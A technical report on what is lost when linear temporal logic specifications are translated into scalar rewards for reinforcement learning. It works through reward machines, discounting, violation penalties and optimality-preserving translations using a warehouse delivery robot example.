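# What is lost when temporal-logic specifications are turned into scalar rewards

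## Temporal-logic specifications and scalar rewards

A temporal-logic specification is a formula that sorts the possible histories of a system into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Temporal logic adds operators for time, such as "always" and "eventually", to ordinary true-or-false logic. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) proposed using it to reason about computer programs, and roboticists later adopted it to state what their machines must do.

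In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where reward is a single number received at each step. People who want the agent to obey a formula therefore usually turn the formula into rewards first, which this report calls a translation. A history either satisfies a formula or doesn't, whereas rewards assign it an amount, and the two can rank the same behaviours differently.

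The running example is a warehouse delivery robot with three requirements, in decreasing order of importance: it must never enter a hazard zone, it must keep visiting stations A and B forever, and it must dock at its charger at some point.

### Agents, policies and rewards

The standard model of such a robot is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states (here, the cell where the robot stands), an initial state, a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. On a wet floor, "move north" might work nine times in ten and otherwise slide the robot east. A run is an endless sequence of states and actions.

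A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines it in the most general way, as a function that takes the whole history so far and returns a probability for each action. A memoryless policy uses only the current state. In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know the transition probabilities and can only act and observe what follows.

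A reward function attaches a number to each transition. Since a run never ends, it yields infinitely many rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and there are two usual ways to boil them down to one value for a policy:

- Discounted reward: the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- Limit-average reward: the limit, as t grows, of the expected value of (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁) / t. If the average never settles, the definition takes the lowest level to which it keeps returning (the "lim inf").

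Under discounting with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.37 at step 100 and less than 0.01 at step 500, so delays reduce the total and the distant future hardly matters. Under the limit average, delays have no effect, but neither does any single event, because a penalty of 100 that the robot incurs once averages out to zero over an endless run. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) argues that discounting is a poor fit for tasks that never end. Pushing γ towards 1 brings the discounted objective closer to long-run performance, but also makes learning slow and unstable.

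### Formulas over time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) formulas are built from atomic propositions, here *hazard*, *A*, *B* and *charge*, rather than from measurements such as coordinates or wheel speeds. A labelling function lists which propositions are true in each state. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this function as a set of event detectors. A detector is often a threshold on a measurement. For example, *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) defines each proposition by a condition g(s) > 0, such as a joint moving more slowly than its speed limit. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) labels transitions instead of states, so a formula can forbid an action as well as a place.

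Besides "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), LTL has four main operators:

- X p ("next"): p holds at the next step.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later step.
- G p ("always"): p holds now and at every later step.
- p U q ("until"): q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it.

X and U are enough to define the others. F p is the same as "true U p", and G p is the same as ¬F¬p, since p always holds exactly when ¬p never holds.

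Operators can nest. GF A means that at every step a visit to A still lies ahead, so the robot visits A infinitely often. The formula doesn't limit the time between visits. A robot that visits A at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on satisfies GF A just as fully as one that visits every minute.

The robot's requirements are then:

1. G ¬hazard
2. GF A ∧ GF B
3. F charge

The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same example, in which an office robot must visit two offices infinitely often, keep out of the conference room while that room is busy, and reach the break room at least once.

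### Violations and delays

G ¬hazard can be violated in a finite number of steps, but F charge cannot. Alpern and Schneider (1985) made this difference exact in *Defining Liveness*. A safety property, such as G ¬hazard, stipulates that something bad never happens. If a run violates it, there is an identifiable point at which it does so, and no continuation from that point can satisfy the property. One step into the hazard zone is therefore a permanent violation. A liveness property, such as F charge, stipulates that something good eventually happens, possibly repeatedly. Every finite stretch of behaviour has some continuation that satisfies it, so a robot that has gone ten thousand steps without charging can still satisfy F charge.

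Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "Charge within 200 steps" is a safety property because a robot that misses the deadline can do nothing later to satisfy it. Signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for real-valued measurements, has such time bounds built in. Many formulas combine safety and liveness. For p U q, the safety part is that p holds until q does, and the liveness part is that q eventually holds. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

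Their definition of liveness considers all logically possible sequences, including ones that a given robot can no longer produce. If the robot slides down a one-way ramp and there is no charger at the bottom, it can no longer satisfy F charge, even though the labels so far don't contradict the formula. Whether a delay has become a failure can therefore depend on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

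### From formula to automaton to product

A formula about infinite runs is awkward to check step by step, so we then convert it into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the labels one at a time. For G ¬hazard, two states are enough, "intact" and "broken". The automaton starts in "intact" and stays there as long as the labels do not contain *hazard*. The first label that does sends it to "broken", where it stays whatever labels follow. The automaton accepts a run if it is in "intact" infinitely often, which here means that it never leaves that state.

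The Büchi condition accepts a run if it visits a marked state infinitely often. It is useful for requirements like GF A ∧ GF B. Manganaris and colleagues draw a three-state automaton for an equivalent requirement, in which a robot patrols two offices. The automaton advances round a loop as the robot reaches one office and then the other, and it returns to its accepting state infinitely often exactly when both visits recur forever. It has no dead end. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) shows that this difference from the two-state machine above is general, at least for deterministic Büchi automata. In an automaton for a liveness property, every state has a path to an accepting state, while in one for a safety property, a run can fail only by taking a step the automaton does not allow. The two-state machine represents such a step by the move to "broken".

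Every LTL formula has an equivalent automaton, but *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) notes that one common type, the deterministic Rabin automaton, can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula. The paper uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata instead, partly because their simpler acceptance condition makes rewards easier to construct. These automata include a few nondeterministic jumps, where the agent has to choose the automaton's next state as well as its own action. Kazemi and colleagues point out that with an arbitrary nondeterministic automaton, choosing well may require knowing future events, so the automaton can understate how often a policy succeeds. They use only automata for which this cannot happen in any MDP.

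The last construction is the product MDP, which runs the robot and the automaton side by side. Each product state pairs the robot's cell with the automaton's state. When the robot acts, its cell changes according to the usual probabilities and the automaton reads the new label. For the delivery robot, the patrol needs three automaton states and charging needs two ("not yet" and "done"), which gives six combinations while the hazard requirement is intact. A seventh state covers everything after a breach. A warehouse of 100 cells therefore gives a product with 700 states.

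The extra states serve as memory. At a junction between A and B, the robot's position alone doesn't determine which way it should turn, but the automaton's state records which station is due. A memoryless policy on the product is therefore a policy with limited memory in the warehouse. Bozkurt and colleagues rely on a known result that, with a suitable automaton, such policies can do as well as possible on any LTL formula.

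"As well as possible" refers to the satisfaction probability, the probability that a run produced by the policy satisfies the formula. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) writes it as an expected value, in which a run scores 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, and treats it as a different objective from discounted reward. Suppose the way from A to B runs past the hazard zone and the robot slips into it once in a thousand crossings. Over an endless patrol it will slip sooner or later, so the probability of satisfying G ¬hazard is zero, the same as for a careless robot that slips once in ten crossings. Most people would much prefer the first robot, but the satisfaction probability does not distinguish between them, even before the formula is translated into a reward.

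### Where priorities come from

It is tempting to join the three requirements with "and" and treat the result as the specification:

G ¬hazard ∧ GF A ∧ GF B ∧ F charge

Writing the requirements as a conjunction drops their ranking. A run satisfies a conjunction exactly when it satisfies every part, and the order in which the parts are written has no effect. A run that avoids the hazard zone but never charges fails, and so does a run that charges and delivers but drives through the hazard zone every hour.

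The omission is harmless if one policy can meet all the requirements with certainty, but it matters when the requirements conflict. If the risky crossing is the only route between A and B, a robot that keeps crossing will eventually enter the hazard zone, and a robot that stops crossing will fail to keep visiting both stations. Every policy then satisfies the conjunction of the requirements with probability zero, so every policy is optimal, including one that heads straight for the hazard.

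A ranked list of requirements determines what the robot should do in the same warehouse. It selects the policies most likely to avoid the hazard, then among those the ones most likely to keep up the patrol, and then the ones most likely to charge. (Such a ranking, in which any gain higher up outweighs every gain lower down, is called a lexicographic order.) The robot stays on its own side, gives up on one of the stations, and charges if it can reach a charger safely. The designer may find this too cautious, but it follows from the ranking they wrote. Kazemi and colleagues study a two-level version that ranks a formula above an ordinary reward. The task is to maximise average reward among the policies that maximise the probability of satisfying the formula.

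A translation can therefore lose only what the specification contained. If a designer wrote a plain conjunction, the specification had no priorities for the translation to lose. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* lists "priority" among the things LTL can express, but it uses the word for order in time (first P, then Q, then T) rather than relative importance.

### Why translate at all

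If an MDP's transition probabilities are known, existing algorithms can compute a policy with the highest probability of satisfying a formula, without using rewards. Reinforcement learning is used when those probabilities are unknown, but its standard algorithms improve a policy using a number received after each action, which a formula does not supply. A finite run can show that G ¬hazard has been violated but not that it is satisfied, while for F charge it can show satisfaction but not violation. No finite run can show whether GF A is satisfied or violated.

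The usual remedy, as Alur and colleagues describe it, is to convert the formula into an automaton, build the product MDP, attach rewards to its transitions so that high reward roughly matches acceptance, and run an off-the-shelf learning algorithm. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also describes most existing work as using an automaton and a product MDP. Reward machines, which are finite-state machines that read labels and output rewards, represent the result compactly.

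Rewards for a long task are hard to write by hand and easy to get wrong. A temporal-logic formula can express an instruction such as "always avoid obstacles and reach the targets in this order", which is close to how people state the task. People can also use the formula to check the finished policy independently. Translating it into scalar rewards makes it possible to use standard reinforcement learning algorithms and benefit from future improvements to them.

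The difficulty is in the third step. The most direct choice is to reward only the runs that satisfy the formula, but Bansal observes in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that such sparse rewards make for poor learning, and so most methods add intermediate rewards. Specifying a task in LTL prevents mismatches between intended and learned behaviour only if the formula captures the intention, the labels are right and the rewards are faithful to the formula. Bozkurt and colleagues overstate this when they claim that LTL "inherently prevents mismatches", and they warn in the same paper that heuristic extra rewards can make the rewards unfaithful to the formula.

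A translation can be faithful in one way but not in others. The most basic requirement is that it be what Alur and colleagues call optimality-preserving, meaning that every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the specification. They require this to hold for all possible transition probabilities, because the reward designer does not know the real ones.

Learning usually stops short of the optimum, however, so it also matters how the reward ranks the other policies. A reward could rank a perfectly reliable robot first but still rank a fast robot that satisfies the formula 60% of the time above a slow one that satisfies it 95% of the time. An agent that never reaches the optimum would then tend towards the fast but less reliable behaviour.

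A scalar reward can also hide the difference between violating the specification and merely scoring low. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for each delivery and a penalty of 100 for entering the hazard zone. Ignoring discounting, a total of 20 could come from a robot that made 20 deliveries and never entered the zone, or from one that made 120 and entered it once. The automaton ends the first run in "intact" and the second in "broken", but both runs have the same total.

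## How reward machines turn a formula into rewards

A reward machine is an automaton that tracks a task, with a number attached to each move. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define the simplest kind by five components:

- U, a finite set of states.
- u₀, the initial state.
- F, a set of terminal states that end the task. It is empty for a task that never ends.
- δᵤ, the update function, which gives the next state from the current state and the current label.
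- δᵣ, the reward function, which gives a number from the same two inputs.

At each step, the machine reads the label and moves to its next state, and the agent receives the number δᵣ returns. In a more general kind of reward machine, δᵣ returns a reward function instead of a number, so a designer can also penalize a robot for, say, the force it puts through its joints.

### From formula to machine

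Suppose the delivery robot must reach A and then B without entering the hazard zone, and the task ends at B. Four machine states are enough: "seek A", "seek B", and the terminal states "done" and "broken".

| Current state | Label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| seek A | *hazard* | broken | 0 |
| seek A | *A*, no *hazard* | seek B | 0 |
| seek A | anything else | seek A | 0 |
| seek B | *hazard* | broken | 0 |
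| seek B | *B*, no *hazard* | done | 1 |
| seek B | anything else | seek B | 0 |

If the robot drives through B on its way to A, it receives no reward. When it returns to B after reaching A, it receives 1. A reward based only on cells and actions could not differ between these two visits. The pair of cell and machine state determines the reward, because entering B gives a reward of 1 in "seek B" and 0 in "seek A". These pairs are the states of a product MDP, and Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a policy has the same expected discounted reward there as in the original problem. Any standard learning algorithm can therefore run on the pairs.

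In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues show how to build such machines automatically. The designer supplies pairs (r : φ) of a number and a formula, and the agent receives r at every step where its history so far satisfies φ. The procedure converts each formula into an automaton for finite histories, runs the automata side by side, and after each step adds up the numbers for those in an accepting state. If the automata have m₁, m₂, …, mₙ states, the machine needs at most m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ states. The construction doesn't cover GF A, which no finite history can settle. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) handles acceptance conditions of that kind for formulas over real-valued measurements.

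Giving a reward at every step has side effects. In one example from *LTL and Beyond*, an agent has to bring coffee to an office, and the formula needs an extra clause so that the agent can't collect the reward a second time by being in the office again. A subtler problem arises with the pair (1 : G ¬hazard), which gives a reward of 1 at every step until the robot enters the hazard zone. A robot that enters at step 1,000 therefore collects about a hundred times as much reward, before discounting, as one that enters at step 10. Both runs violate the formula, and under LTL neither violation is worse than the other.

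### Why the reward needs memory

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that, for limit-average reward, assigning a reward to each state and action cannot in general replace a reward machine. The proof uses the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once.

The model has two states, the road and the station, and its transitions are deterministic. On the road, the car can stay where it is or drive to the station, and from the station it can only drive back. A car that succeeds stays on the road for some number of steps, visits the station, returns, and then stays on the road forever. Let x be the reward for staying on the road. The trip to the station and back adds only two other rewards, which don't affect the average over an endless run, so the successful car's limit average is x. A car that never leaves the road also averages x, but it fails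 the task. Therefore, whatever rewards the designer picks, if the successful policies are optimal, the policy of never leaving the road is optimal too.

Knowing the transition probabilities doesn't help, because the example is deterministic. Giving the car a memory doesn't help either, because the reward still wouldn't depend on the past. A reward machine with three states (no visits, one visit, more than one) solves the problem. If it gives a reward of 1 per step while the count is one and 0 otherwise, a car that visits exactly once gets an average reward of 1, and every other car gets 0. The paper also proves that reward machines can do the same for every LTL formula, provided their input is the full transitions and not just the labels.

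### How learning uses the machine

The simplest way to learn with a reward machine is to run Q-learning on pairs of cell and machine state. Q-learning estimates the discounted future reward for each pair and action, and updates one estimate after each step. This works, but it treats the reward function as a black box. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that somebody had to write the reward function, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent.

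Their main method, counterfactual experience, generates one experience per machine state after every action. Suppose the robot is in "seek A" and drives into B. Ordinary Q-learning records that this move earned nothing. The method also uses the machine to add an imagined experience in which the same move, made in "seek B", earns 1 and ends the task. The robot may therefore already know the way to B by the time it first reaches A. With table-based Q-learning, the method still converges to an optimal policy, because how the robot moves through the warehouse doesn't depend on the machine's state.

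A hierarchical method instead learns a separate small policy for each move between machine states, such as "get from seek A to seek B", and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. It learns fast but can settle on a suboptimal solution, because each small policy is trained to finish its own move as quickly as possible, regardless of how that affects the next move. For example, an agent sent to bring coffee to the office goes to the nearest coffee machine even when using another one would make the whole trip shorter.

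The 2020 experiments compared counterfactual experience and the hierarchical method with ordinary learning on the pairs. In an office gridworld with four tasks, such as delivering coffee without stepping on the decorations, median performance over 60 runs with counterfactual experience quickly reached the optimum. The hierarchical method improved faster at first but levelled off below the optimum. In a Minecraft-like world with ten tasks and rarer rewards, the advantage over ordinary Q-learning was much larger.

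The hardest tests used a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints. One task was to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. By the end of training, agents using counterfactual experience averaged about nine laps. Hierarchical agents averaged about six, because they ran into each turning point at full speed and overshot. Ordinary learning was no better than random after 30 million steps. The hierarchical method did better on a second task, in which the robot had to pass a chain of markers and received a large reward only at the last one. The hierarchical agent reached the last marker in under 90 steps, while agents using counterfactual experience were unreliable and took 120 steps in some runs.

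The extra updates take time. Learning all the Minecraft tasks together took 1.3 minutes with ordinary Q-learning, 49 minutes with counterfactual experience and 62 minutes with the hierarchical method. On the first cheetah task, however, counterfactual experience and the hierarchical method both ran faster than the baseline.

These results measure reward, which reveals little about how often the agents satisfied the formula. In the coffee task, an agent gets a reward of 0 whether it breaks a decoration or wanders around forever, so a low score could mean either. Toro Icarte and colleagues did avoid one distortion by reporting average reward per step instead of discounted reward, which can make a short delay look like a serious failure. In their example, a policy that needs 104 steps where the best needs 100 scores 0.96 of the optimum on average reward, but only 0.66 on discounted reward with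 γ = 0.9 and 0.41 with γ = 0.8.

The experiments also assumed detectors that never err. Two more recent papers drop that assumption. *RM-VLM* (2026) takes its labels from a vision model and treats them as noisy, and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) also deals with noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) removes the detectors and has the machine test raw observations directly.

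### Machines with a stack, and machines with noise

A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can't count without limit or store a path of arbitrary length. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, add a stack, a memory in which the machine can read and replace only the top item. In their main example, an agent must find a treasure in a maze and leave by retracing its steps. The machine puts each move on the stack as the agent enters and removes the moves in reverse order as the agent leaves.

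The stack extends reward machines to tasks that LTL can't express, but translating LTL doesn't require it, because every LTL formula already has a finite automaton. The stack also makes the memory problem worse. With four directions, 20 moves can produce 4²⁰ different stacks, about a trillion. A policy that sees only the top item has four possibilities to handle, and in the maze that is enough, because the top item determines the next move back. Agents with this restricted view learned the task in 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 mazes, while agents that saw the whole stack learned it only in the 5×5 maze.

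Stochastic reward machines give each move a probability distribution over rewards instead of a fixed reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) uses the example of a miner who sells ore at a fluctuating price. The paper studies agents that must infer the machine from the rewards they receive. When the same sequence of events produces different rewards, an algorithm designed for fixed rewards keeps adding states to account for the difference. The paper's algorithm looks for the smallest machine whose average rewards lie within a known error bound of the observed ones. It learned an optimal policy in both of the paper's noisy test environments, while an earlier algorithm designed for fixed rewards ran out of time.

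They also prove that two stochastic machines with the same expected rewards have the same optimal policies, even if the spread of their rewards differs. To a reward-maximising agent, a certain loss of 0.05 is therefore equivalent to a one-in-twenty chance of losing 1, which matters when the loss stands for a violation.

### The price of a violation

The formula determines the machine's states and transitions but not its reward values. Camacho and colleagues pair each formula φ with a reward r, written (r : φ), and the designer has to supply r. If the only reward is a single positive one for success, its size doesn't affect which policy is best. But if violations also carry a penalty, the ratio of reward to penalty can change which policy is best.

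Suppose the robot can reach its goal by two routes, the goal pays 1, and the discount factor is 0.99. The safe route takes 30 steps. The shortcut takes 5, but has a 5% chance of ending in the hazard zone at step 5, for which the designer sets a penalty p. If a reward at step t counts for 0.99ᵗ, the expected discounted rewards are:

- Safe route: 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.740
- Shortcut: 0.99⁵ × (0.95 − 0.05p) ≈ 0.951 × (0.95 − 0.05p)

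The two routes earn the same reward when 0.95 − 0.05p = 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.778, which gives p ≈ 3.4. With a penalty of 1, a seemingly reasonable choice because it makes a violation as bad as success is good, the shortcut earns about 0.856 and the safe route 0.740. An agent that maximises reward therefore takes the shortcut and enters the hazard zone in about one run in twenty, although the safe route satisfies the specification with certainty.

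Discounting causes the problem by taking about 22% off the goal's value for the 25 extra steps, although the formula doesn't penalize delay. Without discounting or any penalty, the routes' expected rewards would be 1 and 0.95, equal to their satisfaction probabilities. Even a discount factor of 0.999 would make the safe route better without a penalty. Practitioners often choose the discount factor to make learning stable, but here it also determines whether the robot obeys its specification.

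If the shortcut's risk is h instead of 5%, the penalty has to exceed roughly 0.222/h − 1, which is about 21 for a risk of 1% and 221 for a risk of 0.1%. No finite penalty works for every h, and the designer usually doesn't know h in advance. With a penalty of 1, saving 25 steps is worth any risk below 11%, and with a penalty of 100, it is still worth a risk of 0.2%. Some designers would accept that last trade, but it isn't what they asked for if they ranked G ¬hazard above everything else.

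Under stronger assumptions, a finite penalty can be enough to enforce safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) assumes that an unsafe action always leads to a violation within a known number of steps, which excludes an action with only a 5% risk of violation. It then derives a penalty large enough to make every safe action better than an unsafe one. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) studies when a fixed penalty gives the same solutions as a hard constraint. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) restates the result that a large enough penalty does this in its setting, but finds that the guarantee allows a small risk if the agent also earns a bonus for acting randomly, as in some popular algorithms.

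*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) does allow for chance. For undiscounted tasks that end, it gives a penalty meant to minimise the probability of a violation whatever the other rewards are. The penalty is the range of the rewards times the longest expected time to finish, divided by a measure of how much the choice of policy changes the chance of ending safely. With a reward of −1 per step, 0 at the goal and only the two routes above, this gives 1 × 30 / 0.05 = 600. Comparing the routes directly gives 500, so the formula is sufficient here but isn't the exact threshold that the paper presents it as. The formula also requires quantities that the agent doesn't know, so the agent estimates the penalty as it learns. Simply choosing an enormous penalty has a drawback too. In the paper's test with a lava pit and unreliable movement, large penalties slowed learning and small ones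 led to more failures.

In practice, people tend to pick the reward values by hand. One experiment in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) gives a reward of 100 when the specification currently holds, 0 when it doesn't hold yet and −40 when it is definitely false. These values distinguish a delay from a violation, but the penalty for a violation is only 0.4 times the reward for success, far below the 3.4 times that the warehouse would need. In *ARM-FM*, Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the whole reward machine from a task description, and their agents solved three hard gridworld tasks on which the baselines made no progress. The language model then sets the penalty for a violation, and someone still has to check it.

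In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated how much crash risk published driving rewards accept. These rewards were not derived from formulas, but they raise the same problem. Of the nine reward functions they could evaluate, seven scored a drive that crashes halfway higher than leaving the car parked. For all nine, they worked out the crash rate at which driving becomes no better than staying parked. Even under the most cautious function, that rate was about 2,000 times their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. One of the nine was written for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. They concede that a realistic crash penalty could teach a poor driver never to move, and suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to the realistic level as the driving improves.

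## When maximising reward also maximises the chance of satisfying the formula

In the warehouse with the risky shortcut, the safe route was the better one with a discount factor of 0.999 but not with 0.99. To choose the right discount factor, the designer would have to know how risky the shortcut is and how long the safe route takes, which are the things the agent is supposed to learn. A better-designed reward might work without that knowledge. Whether one exists depends mostly on how the agent adds up its rewards. No such reward exists if the agent discounts them, but one does if it averages them, though averaging has a drawback.

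### What an optimality-preserving translation has to do

An optimality-preserving translation has to work for all possible transition probabilities, so Alur and colleagues let it use only the states, actions, initial state, labelling function and formula. The designer has to use these to choose a single reward machine, and a discount factor if the agent discounts rewards.

Without this restriction, the problem would be trivial. A designer who knew the probabilities could compute the best policy and give a reward of 1 for every action that agrees with it. That reward would preserve optimality, but learning would be unnecessary because the designer would already have the best policy.

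The condition requires only that every reward-maximising policy also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. Several policies may reach that maximum probability, and the reward can be higher for some of them, such as the fastest.

### Why no discounted reward works

Suppose the robot has to satisfy F charge, and its only reward is 1 on reaching a charger, with a discount factor of 0.99. One charger is a single step away across a ledge. The robot makes it nine times in ten, and otherwise falls to a spot from which it can never charge. Another charger is 20 steps away along a corridor where nothing can go wrong. The expected discounted rewards are:

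- Ledge: 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891
- Corridor: 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818

The agent takes the ledge, although the corridor satisfies the formula with certainty. It would take the corridor only if γ²⁰ > 0.9γ, which requires a discount factor above about 0.9945. For a corridor of 200 steps, the factor would have to exceed about 0.9995.

A cautious designer might pick a discount factor of 0.9999, which is high enough for corridors of up to about 1,050 steps, far longer than any in a warehouse of 100 cells. But delays can also come from chance. If a short corridor ends at a door that opens with probability q at each attempt, the robot eventually gets through with probability 1, yet the door is worth more than the ledge only if 1 − γ is smaller than about q/9. If the door opens once in 100,000 attempts, then at γ = 0.9999 it is worth 0.09 and the ledge 0.90. The designer has to choose γ without knowing q, and for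 every γ below 1 there is some q small enough to make the ledge worth more than the door.

This example used one particular reward, but Alur and colleagues prove that no other discounted reward does better. Their proof needs only four states. From the start, a direct action leads to the goal, or with some probability to a dead end. A patient action leads to a waiting state, which the agent leaves for the goal with some probability at each step. The argument then goes as follows:

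1. Suppose the direct action always works and the waiting state never releases the agent. Only the direct action satisfies the formula, so the reward has to value it more highly, by some margin ε.
2. Because of discounting, there is a step t after which all remaining rewards together are worth at most ε/2.
3. Now let the waiting state release the agent with a probability so small that the agent almost certainly waits past step t. The patient action now satisfies the formula with probability 1, but its expected reward has barely risen above what waiting forever earned, plus at most ε/2.
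4. Let the direct action fail very occasionally. It still earns more than the patient action, but its satisfaction probability is now below 1.

The argument doesn't limit the reward machine's memory, so even a reward that depends on the entire history fails. A small change to the proof gives the same result for safety formulas such as G ¬hazard.

### What averaging can and can't do

With limit-average rewards, maximising reward also maximises the chance of satisfying either kind of formula. For F charge, the machine gives 0 at each step until the robot charges and 1 at each step afterwards. For G ¬hazard, it gives 1 at each step until the robot enters the hazard zone and 0 at each step afterwards. Summing the rewards for G ¬hazard would favour late violations over early ones, as the previous section showed, but averaging them over an endless run gives 0 whether the robot enters at step 10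 or step 10 million.

A run therefore averages 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't, so a policy's limit-average reward equals its probability of satisfying the formula. This holds for every policy, so the translation preserves the whole ranking of policies. The reward also gives the robot no reason to reach the charger sooner, which matches the formula because the formula sets no deadline.

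Recurring visits are harder to reward correctly. The obvious machine for GF A, which requires visiting A infinitely often, gives 1 at each visit and so rewards frequency. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that is certain to visit A every ten steps with one that has a 0.5 chance of visiting A at every step and a 0.5 chance of never visiting it. The second policy has a higher average reward per step (0.5 against 0.1), but it satisfies the formula with probability 0.5 instead of 1.

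A machine could allow longer gaps and give 1 at every step as long as the last visit to A was at most 50 steps ago. Then a robot that returns every ten steps averages 1, as it should. But a robot that returns every 1,000 steps averages only about 0.05, although it also satisfies GF A. Raising the 50-step limit only moves the problem to longer gaps, because a machine with finitely many states can't measure gaps of every length.

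Alur and colleagues turn this into a theorem, which states that no machine that reads only the labels preserves optimality for GF A in every MDP. If A holds at every step, or at none, the machine eventually repeats a cycle of its states. Every "always A" cycle must have a higher average reward than every "never A" cycle, since otherwise the reward would fail to favour the right option in a simple choice between the two. The machine has finitely many such cycles, so the difference is always at least some ε > 0. Consider a run that repeats a "never A" cycle many times, visits A once, and starts again. With enough repetitions, its average reward is as close as we like to that of the "never A" cycle, although it visits A infinitely often. A policy that stays on A forever with probability slightly below 1 therefore has a higher average reward, even though it is less likely to satisfy the formula.

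### Rewards that work once a parameter is large enough

In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues proposed the first general scheme for model-free learning, in which the agent doesn't estimate the transition probabilities. They used a Rabin automaton, which has a list of pairs of "bad" and "good" sets of transitions. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes bad transitions only finitely often and good ones infinitely often. The scheme picks one pair, penalises its bad transitions and rewards its good ones. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for some pair, every reward-maximising policy also does, provided the penalty is large enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1.

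Hahn and colleagues refute this with two small examples. In one, a robot starts in a corner of a two-by-two grid. A move from there takes it to one of the two neighbouring cells at random, and resting forever in either neighbour satisfies the formula. The cell diagonally opposite the start is forbidden. The right policy is to move once and rest wherever the robot lands, which succeeds with probability 1. But the two neighbours belong to different pairs, and the reward covers only one pair. A robot that lands in the unrewarded neighbour therefore moves on and risks entering the forbidden cell. If both directions are equally likely, this policy succeeds with probability 2/3.

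The other example needs only one pair and no penalties. Its reward again measures how often the robot makes the good transitions, so a policy that succeeds with any probability above one half earns more reward than one that is certain to succeed but makes those transitions less often. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), which reviews this line of work, also takes these counterexamples to show that the 2014 translation was not entirely correct.

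Hahn and colleagues propose a replacement that starts from the product MDP, built with a suitable limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. A run of this product succeeds if it makes accepting transitions infinitely often. The replacement adds a target state and a parameter ζ between 0 and 1. Each accepting transition now leads to the target with probability 1 − ζ and continues as before with probability ζ. The agent's only objective is to reach the target.

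A run that makes k accepting transitions and then no more reaches the target with probability 1 − ζᵏ. A run that makes infinitely many reaches it with probability 1, however far apart they are. The slow patrol and the fast patrol therefore get the same value, which is impossible with any label-based machine. However, this method overvalues runs that make many accepting transitions and then fail, because they still get credit for those transitions.

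Suppose the robot has to patrol A and B forever without entering the hazard zone, and completes one accepting transition per round. The direct route carries a 0.1% risk of entering the zone in each round, while a detour carries a single 10% risk at the start. The robot will eventually enter the zone on the direct route, so the probability of satisfying the formula is 0 there and 0.9 on the detour. With ζ = 0.99, however, the robot reaches the target with probability 0.909 on the direct route and 0.9 on the detour, so the agent picks the direct route even though it is certain to violate the formula.

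The order reverses once 1 − ζ falls below about nine times the risk per round, so here ζ has to exceed about 0.991. If the risk were one in a million, ζ would have to exceed 0.99999. Some owners would prefer the direct route anyway, because a robot that averages a thousand safe rounds may wear out before it slips. Setting ζ to 0.99 in effect judges the robot over about 100 rounds, which may be a sensible objective but is different from maximising the chance of satisfying the formula.

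Hahn and colleagues prove that for every finite MDP and formula, there is a threshold below 1 above which every ζ gives an optimal policy. Their proof shows that ζ is high enough if 1 − ζ, multiplied by the largest expected number of accepting transitions a run can make before it settles into the part of the product where it will stay, is smaller than the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policies and the next best. In the patrol example, this condition is 999 × (1 − ζ) < 0.9, which requires a ζ above 0.9991 and is stricter than necessary. The expected number of transitions and the gap both depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

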